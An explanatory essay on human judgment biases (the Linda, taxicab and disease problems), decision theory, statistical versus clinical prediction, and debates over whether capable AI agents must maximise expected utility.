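# Should AI decide like fallible people or like an ideal reasoner?

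## What the psychology of judgment found, and what perfect rationality means

People judge probabilities and make choices largely by mental shortcuts. These shortcuts usually work well, but they also lead different people to make the same kinds of errors, in the same direction. Two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, began to document these errors around 1970. Their experiments cast doubt on the assumption, made in much of economics, that people decide rationally. Kahneman received the Nobel Prize in Economics for the work in 2002, six years after Tversky died.

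Anyone who builds a machine to make decisions has to choose a model for it. The model could be a human decision-maker, including the faults, or the ideal reasoner of probability theory, whose beliefs never conflict and who always takes the option with the best expected result. Some researchers instead want simple rules that suit the setting where they are used, or a machine that makes the best use of limited computing time. Choosing among these requires some idea of what people get wrong, and by what standard it is wrong.

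Kahneman and Tversky called the shortcuts heuristics. A person using a heuristic reaches a judgment from a small part of the available information. A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgments to depart from a stated standard of rationality in a predictable direction. Judgments of the same case can also vary without leaning in any particular direction, a fault Kahneman called noise. In *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, he told Frueh about insurance underwriters who differed by about 50% on identical cases, where their executives expected 10%.

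Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with. A ruler can check someone's estimate of a line's length, but no instrument can measure the probability that a stranger works in a bank, and two people who know different things can reasonably give different figures. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, therefore used a weaker test, which was whether a person's probabilities were consistent with one another.

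### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

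That answer cannot be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description covers only some of the cases that the first one covers. In symbols, with T for "bank teller" and F for "feminist":

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T)

The last term is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed P(T). If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance that she is both is 4.5%. The rule holds for any probabilities, whether or not the two traits are correlated, so people can apply it without knowing anything about Linda.

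Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer by resemblance, a heuristic they called representativeness. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does. When 88 students ranked a list of statements by how well Linda matched the typical member of each group, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. Other people ranked the same statements by probability, and their average ranks were almost identical to the students', with a correlation of 0.98. Kahneman later called this kind of swap, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one, attribute substitution, and he discusses it in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*.

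The two psychologists expected the error to vanish once they made the logic plain, and they describe their attempts as "increasingly desperate manipulations". They changed the first option to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57% still rated the combination higher. They asked which statement people would rather bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% chose the combination. They also printed the correct argument next to the argument from resemblance and asked which was more convincing, and 65% chose resemblance. Statistical training helped, but only in some formats. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements directly. When the statements appeared in a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as beginners.

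Medical expertise did not help much either. Practising physicians ranked the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung by likelihood. Partial paralysis is rare in such patients and shortness of breath is common. The physicians tended to rank the two together as more likely than paralysis alone. Across five such problems, the error rate averaged 91%.

Critics, notably the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, reply that the subjects may have understood the words differently from the experimenters. In ordinary talk, "Linda is a bank teller" can suggest that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They asked 62 physicians whether they had taken the single symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no. They also ran an experiment that never used the word "probability". Subjects saw a die with four green faces and two red ones and chose a sequence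 of colours, which would win them $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't turn up without it. Even with real money at stake, 65% chose the longer sequence, which has a share of greens closer to the die's.

The wording of the question still matters. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite an earlier experiment in which only 22% made the error when asked how many of 100 people would fit each description.

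### The taxicab problem

The second result is about how people combine a general fact with a particular piece of evidence. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests under the same conditions show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

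Imagine 100 such accidents, with the colours in their usual proportions. Fifteen involve Blue cabs, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them Blue. Eighty-five involve Green cabs, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those Blue. That makes 29 reports of a Blue cab, of which 12 are true, and 12/29 is about 41%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

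P(Blue given report) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

Even after the testimony, the cab was more likely Green. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, found that people typically put the probability that it was Blue at 80%, which is the reliability of the witness. That answer ignores the base rate, the share of cabs that are Blue, and psychologists call this error base-rate neglect.

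The same mistake occurs in medicine. Tversky and Kahneman recount a study in which 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Almost half said that a person with a positive result has a 95% chance of having the disease. Eleven gave the right answer, which is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people yields one true case and about 50 false alarms.

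People do use base rates in some versions of the problem. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out, nearly everyone correctly said 15%. When they kept the witness but said that the two companies were the same size and that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the typical answer fell to 60%. The arithmetic is the same as in the original problem, but people can infer from the new figure that Green's drivers are careless, and they give weight to causes.

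People can also make the opposite error, giving the base rate too much weight and the evidence too little. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, gave 48 people cab problems and also problems of the same structure about drawing coloured balls from urns. In one urn version they saw three balls, all pointing to the rarer kind of urn. The correct probability averaged 88%, but their answers averaged 36%. The sample was small, mostly students at one German university in 1988, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people have a single bias in handling evidence. Presenting the numbers as frequencies did not help in this experiment, contrary to some earlier findings.

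### The disease problem, losses and anchors

The third result is about choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 22% chose the certain option.

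The two pairs are the same, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. A person may reasonably prefer either the sure option or the gamble. The problem is that support for the sure option dropped by 50 percentage points because the description changed. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* notes that the effect is weaker, though still present, when one person sees both versions.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with their prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

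Loss aversion, a separate part of the theory, means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. It explains why most people turn down an even bet on a coin toss.

Such preferences can cost people money. In another experiment, people faced two choices at once, one between gains and one between losses, and 73% picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% picked the pair that gave a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better because the odds are the same but the win is $10 larger and the loss $10 smaller. When the experimenters added up the options and showed the totals to a new group, everyone chose the better one.

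Anchoring, finally, is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. When people estimate the height of Mount Everest, those first given a figure that is plainly too low make lower estimates than those first given one that is plainly too high.

### Fast and slow thinking

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman grouped these findings under two labels. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking, which forms an impression of Linda before anyone has thought about sets. System 2 is slow, effortful thinking, which multiplies 0.15 by 0.80. In his account, System 1 constantly produces answers and System 2 sometimes checks them. People overrate System 2 because it is the part they notice. Kahneman said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman* that most mental work happens silently, and that the reasons people give afterwards often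 explain their conclusions without having caused them.

Several kinds of evidence fit the division. Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that people under a tight deadline more often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion. In the Linda experiments, subjects who got the answer wrong usually accepted the conjunction rule once someone stated it. One told the experimenters, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." That subject knew the rule but did not apply it. When Marshall and Meins had adults think aloud to prompt them to apply the rule, errors about people like Linda became less common.

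The main objection is that the account groups together features that can occur separately. Descriptions of System 1 usually make it quick, effortless, unconscious, unintended and hard to stop, and give System 2 the opposite features. If these were two real kinds of thinking, the features in each set should occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that nobody has shown that they do, and that many familiar activities mix features from both sets. An experienced driver steers with little effort or attention, yet drives on purpose and can stop at will.

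Quick answers can also be correct. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer under time pressure and then for a considered one. Many of those whose final answer was right had been right the first time, so they didn't need slow thought to correct a faulty intuition.

Defenders of the theory have conceded some of this. In 2013, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed defining the fast kind of thinking by one feature, that it makes no demand on working memory (the store that holds a few items in mind while a person works on them), and treating speed and the other features as common but not essential. That seems the safer reading. "System 1" is a handy name for quick and effortless judgment, but a quick judgment need not be unconscious or mistaken.

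### What held up when others repeated the experiments

Many psychology findings have failed to replicate over the past fifteen years or so, including some that Kahneman's book relied on, but the core results on judgment have held up rather well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated, including the disease problem and anchoring, and the anchoring effect was stronger than in the original research.

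Both clear failures were cases of social priming, the claim that a slight, unnoticed cue can shift people's attitudes or behaviour. In one, participants guessed the time of day in photographs, some of which contained an American flag, and then answered questions about politics. The original study had found that the flag made people more conservative, but Klein and colleagues found an effect close to zero. They found the same for the other cue, a faint picture of banknotes that was supposed to make people more favourable to the existing social order. Other teams had trouble replicating the most famous priming result, in which words associated with old age made students walk more slowly. Kahneman had given such work a chapter of his book, and in 2017 he conceded that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

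A larger project, *Many labs 2* (2018), repeated 28 findings from across psychology with 15,305 people, and 15 of the findings held. By comparison, the judgment results look reliable, though not uniformly. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested Linda on 1,032 people, asking each group about only one description. Out of 100 women like Linda, people estimated on average that about 10 were bank tellers and about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The effect therefore appeared even when people estimated frequencies, which bears on the dispute about wording. But a matching sketch of James, a bohemian who might be a Republican or a Republican artist, produced no such effect, so the error evidently depends on the details of the story.

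Findings about choices involving money have also replicated unevenly. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* confirmed that people avoid risk more when they stand to gain (84%) than when they stand to lose (56%), and that they are readier to buy a theatre ticket after losing $10 in cash than after losing the ticket itself. It did not replicate the well-known finding that people are much more willing to make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 item than on a $125 one. The figures were 11% and 7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So few people would make the trip in either case that there was little room for a difference to appear.

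### What an ideal reasoner would do

The standard behind all these experiments is decision theory, which predates them. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the theory came out of the analysis of games of chance, and that its founders meant it as a model of an idealised decision-maker rather than a description of real ones. Ideal rationality, in the sense that matters for AI, means beliefs that obey probability theory and choices that maximise expected utility, with no limit on computation.

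Beliefs are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 1, and a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a practical reason to be coherent, which is that someone with incoherent beliefs can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks that Linda has a 30% chance of being a bank teller and a 50% chance of being a feminist bank teller, and will trade at those odds. That person will sell for 30 cents a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a bank teller, and buy for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller. Together, the trades cost 20 cents. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel, and if she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays, so in both cases the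 person loses the 20 cents. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person also has to pay $1 on the ticket they sold, and loses $1.20.

Coherence governs beliefs at one moment. When evidence arrives, the ideal reasoner revises them by Bayes' rule, as in the cab problem:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in.

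To choose between options, the ideal reasoner assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results for each option. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the best option has the highest. In the disease problem, if u(n) is the utility of saving n people, the sure option is worth u(200) and the gamble is worth ⅓ × u(600) + ⅔ × u(0). Someone who counts every life the same will be indifferent between them, while someone who dreads the worst case will take the sure option. Both are rational, as long as they choose the same way when the outcomes are described as deaths. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One of these conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A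 to C.

This ideal is demanding in some ways, but it places no limits on what a reasoner may want, so an ideally rational agent can pursue terrible ends. It also doesn't specify starting beliefs, so a reasoner who begins with absurd probabilities and updates them flawlessly is coherent, but may stay wrong about the world for a long time.

The ideal is impossible to meet in full because it requires too much computation. To hold a complete set of probabilities over 30 yes-or-no questions, a reasoner may need more than a billion numbers, one for almost every combination of answers. This is partly why Kahneman disliked hearing that he had proved people irrational. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the economists' standard is "totally infeasible for a finite mind".

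### Four aims for AI, and three separate questions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used AI textbook, sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern how a machine thinks or only how it acts, and by whether the standard is people or an ideal of rationality. This gives four aims: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

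The Linda problem shows how much the four approaches differ. A machine built to think humanly should judge Linda less likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and should do so because she resembles the latter. Cognitive scientists build such models to learn about the mind. A machine built to act humanly need only give the same answer, by any method. This is the aim behind Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A machine that thinks rationally would derive the right answer from the rules of logic and probability. One that acts rationally would place the right bet, however it arrived at it. Russell and Norvig favour acting rationally, but they grant that perfect rationality is impossible in any complicated setting.

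Arguments over whether AI should decide like people or like an ideal reasoner often fail to distinguish how fast a system decides, how often it errs, and whether its errors resemble human ones. The labels "fast" and "slow" make these easier to confuse because so many of the famous errors occur in quick judgments.

Fast judgments can be right. The first moves that occur to a chess master are all strong, as Kahneman liked to point out, and the master's slow thinking only has to choose among them. Even base-rate neglect often does no harm. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* pairs the cab problem with one about limousines, where 60% are Yellow and a witness who is right 70% of the time reports a Yellow one. Someone who ignores the 60% will still correctly conclude that the limousine was probably Yellow, since the actual probability is 78%.

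Slowing down does not guarantee the right answer either, because extra thought is little use to someone who does not know, or does not think of, the right method. Marshall and Meins also used a game with poker chips. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of two blue chips and eight red ones. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag of eight blue chips and two red ones. The team's chance of winning is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, and the single player's is 20%, yet in earlier research 29% of adults backed the team in a similar game. Thinking aloud had reduced errors about people's characters, but it made no difference to errors about the chips.

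Likeness to people is different from both, since two systems can each fail on one case in ten and never fail on the same case. An error is human-like when it falls on a case, or in a direction, where people also tend to go wrong. In the cab problem, the human-like error is to answer 80%. A machine that ignored the witness and answered 15% would also be wrong, but its answer would be closer to the truth than most people's and its error less human-like.

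## The case for machines more rational than people

In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), the text of a 2017 talk to economists, Kahneman argues for handing decisions to machines mainly because human judgment is noisy. He says most human errors are better viewed as random scatter than as bias, because people who see the same thing twice respond differently. He concludes, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." In his view, even a mediocre algorithm can beat a person simply by removing the noise. Where no algorithm can do the job, he says, people should imitate one by following a fixed procedure.

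He applied this to personal choices as well. He thought a program that had watched someone choose many times could choose better for them than they do, because it would apply their tastes consistently. This is the most doubtful part of the talk, because someone who orders fish one night and lamb the next may be inconsistent or may just like variety, and nobody can tell which from the orders alone.

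Kahneman ended with a story about a novelist planning a book about a love triangle between two people and a robot, who asked how the robot would differ from the people. Kahneman said it would be better at statistics, less taken with stories, more emotionally intelligent, and wiser. By wisdom he meant broad framing, the habit of looking at choices together instead of one at a time. In the paired bets described earlier, most people ended up with the worse combination because they treated each bet separately. An expected-utility maximiser adds up the outcomes before it chooses, so it can't make that mistake.

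His later remarks were just as firm. According to Relihan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he said in 2018 that people and machines can work together "provided that machines have the last word". He made an exception for emergencies, such as when a bank employee notices that the algorithm has approved a loan to someone who had been arrested for fraud. But he thought such cases were rare, and expected people who could override an algorithm to do so too often. In Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022), he said that AI would soon be better than people because it learns faster.

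Leaf (2017), in *Brainstorm Health Daily*, reported Kahneman's view that AI was advancing in System 1 thinking and that software would soon help executives judge mergers. Around 2023 Kahneman told Duke, in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, that AI was associative, as System 1 is, and could not reason logically. Reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have since made that last point out of date. But his case for machines depended on their weighing the evidence in the same way every time, which does not require logical reasoning.

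### How much noise there is, and why it matters

Kahneman's favourite evidence came from the insurance company mentioned earlier. MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018) describes what he called a noise audit, in which he and his colleagues wrote six realistic cases and gave them to 50 of the company's underwriters, each working alone. In an interview quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he explained that they measured noise by dividing the difference between two underwriters' premiums for the same case by the average of the two. If one underwriter quotes $7,500 and another $12,500, the difference of $5,000 is 50% of the $10,000 average, which is roughly what the audit found.

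A natural reply is that such errors cancel out. Olivier Sibony, who wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, told Fortune India that this is the most common misconception about the subject. A buyer who overpays for half of its acquisitions and bids too little for the other half has not paid the right price on average in any sense that helps. Statisticians express the same point in a formula:

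mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Suppose the right premium in the example is $10,000. One underwriter's quote is $2,500 too high and the other's is $2,500 too low, so together they have noise but no bias. If both had quoted $12,500, they would have a bias of $2,500 and no noise, and the mean squared error would be the same.

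Some of the scatter comes from one person's good and bad days, and some from the fact that certain people are harsher than others across the board. Kahneman told Duke that the most interesting part is neither of these. One judge is lenient with young defendants, another is severe with them, and a third cares most about fraud, and each is quite consistent. An algorithm that handles every case removes all of this variation at once. (That is true of a fixed formula, though not of chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time.)

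A noise audit is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Disagreement about the same case among people with the same job is enough to show that something is wrong. For the same reason, an audit can't show that an algorithm would be more accurate. A formula that charged everyone $400 would have no noise, even if $400 was the wrong price. To compare accuracy, researchers need cases in which the outcome eventually became known.

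### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those from equations that used the same test scores and personal histories. In a later paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl counted 136 such comparisons and concluded that the equation almost always predicted at least as well as the clinician.

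Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that, across studies of health and behaviour, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. The advantage is modest but consistent, and even when the two are equally accurate, mechanical prediction is preferable wherever it costs less than an expert's time.

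Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* pooled five decades of research covering 259 task environments and found that human judgments in these tasks were, on average, fairly accurate.

People combine information badly, even when they have noticed what matters. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected examples in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one, expert doctors scored several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, and gave each biopsy an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived. But the doctors' scores for the separate features did predict survival once a statistician combined them in an equation.

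These findings apply only when the person and the equation have the same facts, in a form that can be written down as numbers. Dawes limited his claims to such problems in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Meehl illustrated the exception with a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, but people think they have found such exceptions more often than they have.

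In 1955, long before he met Tversky, Kahneman had to design an interview for Israeli combat recruits. He was a 21-year-old lieutenant and had just read Meehl. He told the interviewers to stop judging how good a soldier each recruit would be and instead ask factual questions about six traits, scoring each trait before moving to the next. One of them complained, "You are turning us into robots." As a compromise, he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall impression. The new interview predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old one had. To his surprise, the closing impression was as accurate as the average of the six scores and added something to them, and the army combined the two. So intuition can improve a formula, at least when it comes after the separate judgments, which is in some tension with his later advice to replace people wherever possible.

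### Why a model of the judge beats the judge

An equation that imitates an expert's judgments can predict outcomes better than the expert does, even if no real outcomes were used to fit it. A researcher collects a clinician's past judgments and fits an equation that reproduces them as closely as possible. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when the equation should outperform the clinician and tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using patients' personality tests. The model was more accurate than the psychologist for 26 of the 29.

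Suppose an interviewer's considered view gives one candidate 7 points and another 6, and the first really is better. But the interviewer's mood randomly moves each rating up or down by a point. The possible results are 8 against 7, 8 against 5, 6 against 7, and 6 against 5, all equally likely, so the interviewer picks the wrong person one time in four. An equation that captured only the interviewer's usual way of scoring would give 7 and 6 every time.

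The general version uses correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If R is the correlation between the judge and the model of the judge, then:

judge's accuracy = R × model's accuracy + √(1 − R²) × accuracy of whatever the model leaves out

At the University of Illinois, graduate students tried to predict other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while models of their predictions reached 0.50. If the part of the predictions that the models left out was noise, a correlation of 0.66 between the graduate students' predictions and the models' would explain the gap, since 0.66 × 0.50 is 0.33. That part could also contain real insight, such as an informative combination of facts that a simple equation misses. But if the correlation between the two sets of predictions was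 0.66, the part left out would need a correlation of about 0.23 with the grades for the graduate students to match their models.

Dawes reports the following average correlations for five prediction tasks:

| What people predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
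| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

For the random-weights column, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 equations for each task with weights chosen at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. On average, these did about as well as the models of the experts. The experts' skill evidently lay in knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. How much weight they gave each fact hardly mattered, as long as it stayed the same from case to case.

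Dawes knew of one published exception, in which people did better than models of their own judgment. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models were right 72% of the time. But some of the financial ratios used in the predictions had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the loan officers they were based on.

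People also told Dawes that he must have used poor judges. He replied that in 25 years nobody had produced better ones. A university dean objected that the correlations were tiny, 0.4 for the equation and 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". This fairly describes how little anyone can predict about a 20-year-old's career, but it gives little reason to prefer the committee's less accurate predictions.

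### The bail study

The clinical studies were mostly small and used simple equations. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, reported a much larger test. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the decision depended on a prediction. The data covered about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released roughly 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

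The researchers trained a machine-learning model on part of the data to predict missed court dates from age, the current charge and the criminal record. They then ranked other defendants by predicted risk and simulated a policy of jailing the riskiest first. The policy cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% when it jailed as many people as the judges did. It could also jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%.

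These estimates are uncertain because the simulated policy releases many defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody knows whether they would have skipped court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. But a judge sees things that the records omit. If two men look the same on paper and the judge jails the one who arrived drunk and shouting, the other man's behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed man would have done.

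The researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they receive similar cases more or less at random. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and chooses ten of them to jail. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without having to guess how anyone would have behaved. The algorithm did better in comparisons of this kind. The stricter judges had jailed extra people from all levels of risk, rather than starting with the most dangerous.

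The study also connects with the older work on clinicians. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model also did better than the judges, so whatever they were picking up in the courtroom misled them more than it helped.

However, all these gains are simulated. When Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score, the law professor Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that the rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. Kentucky's score was much cruder than the New York model, and judges were free to ignore it. Kahneman would presumably have blamed that freedom. A judge might answer that the risk of a missed court date is only one of the things to weigh when deciding whether to jail someone.

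### The money pump

A more theoretical argument than better prediction is that any agent with inconsistent preferences can be led into a certain loss through a series of trades, each of which it finds attractive. Philosophers call this a money pump. It exploits inconsistent preferences in the same way that the losing set of bets on Linda exploited inconsistent beliefs.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers.

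1. A trader offers C in exchange for A. The agent prefers C, so it pays $1 and swaps.
2. The trader offers B in exchange for C. The agent prefers B, so it pays another $1.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B. The agent prefers A, so it pays a third dollar.

The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. No agent that ranks its options by utility can be exploited this way, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A.

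An agent that knows the trader's whole plan can do better. It will realise that if it swaps C for B, it will then pay to swap B for A, and it prefers C to A. So it makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C, having paid $1 for something it wanted.

But foresight doesn't help against every pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses better-designed ones in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent can pay $1 now to have A for good, or wait. If it waits, it can take B or wait again. If it waits again, it can choose between A and C for free. The agent reasons backward. At the last stage it would choose C, so at the middle stage its choice is between B and C, and it would take B. Its choice now is therefore between paying $1 for A and getting B for free. If it prefers A to B by more than $1, it pays, even though it could have had A for free by waiting twice.

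Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used arguments of this kind in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017) to predict what very capable machines will be like. If inconsistency makes a machine lose things it values, then its engineers, or the machine itself, have a reason to remove it, and the resulting machine will look like an expected-utility maximiser. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this predicts less than it seems to, because an agent that paid to go round in circles all day would count as a perfect utility maximiser if it valued going round in circles. The argument works only if the agent is assumed to care about the options and the money, and not about the trading.

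### Whether a capable agent must maximise expected utility

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more direct attack in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI often cite as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had. He found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, covers only agents that meet all of its conditions, and doesn't show that breaking one exposes an agent to losses.

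He concentrates on the completeness condition. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often have gaps. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music. If they were indifferent, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay would make them prefer law, but usually it doesn't.

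Such a person might fall for a money pump too, but they can avoid it. They might trade law with the extra $1,000 for music, since they don't prefer either, and then trade music for law without the $1,000. They would then be $1,000 worse off than when they began. The cyclic agent made each trade because it preferred the new option, but this person has no preference that leads them to make either trade. Thornley points out that they can protect themselves by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this simple policy, they would refuse law without the $1,000 because they had already given up law with it.

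One reply is that this policy makes the agent's choices depend arbitrarily on its past. Two people face the same choice between music and plain law, but the policy bars one of them from choosing law because of an offer that is no longer open. Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. That principle may well be right about rationality, but it is an extra premise, and an agent loses no money by rejecting it.

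John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They pictured an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each hold a veto. Suppose the committee has two members, and a coin toss decides which of two trades it is offered. One trade gives the first member 10 points and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. Each member would veto the trade that hurts it, so the committee never trades. But if they agree before the toss to accept either trade, each can expect to gain 4.5 points, so both want the agreement. An agent that keeps making such agreements gradually fills in its gaps.

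This is the stronger reply, because it gives the agent a motive of its own. But it assumes the agent can foresee such trades and bind itself, and it supports only a prediction about where some agents will end up, not a theorem about all of them. Thornley's narrow claim and the case against cycles both still hold. A designer who wants a machine that traders can't exploit has to prevent cycles in its preferences, but does not have to make it rank every pair of options.

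### When every copy makes the same mistake

One benefit of noise is that different people make different mistakes. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten, independently. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same algorithm with the same error rate, that chance rises to one in ten, even though no lender has become less accurate. Real lenders' mistakes are not independent, so this example exaggerates the difference. But Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when competing firms all adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own method.

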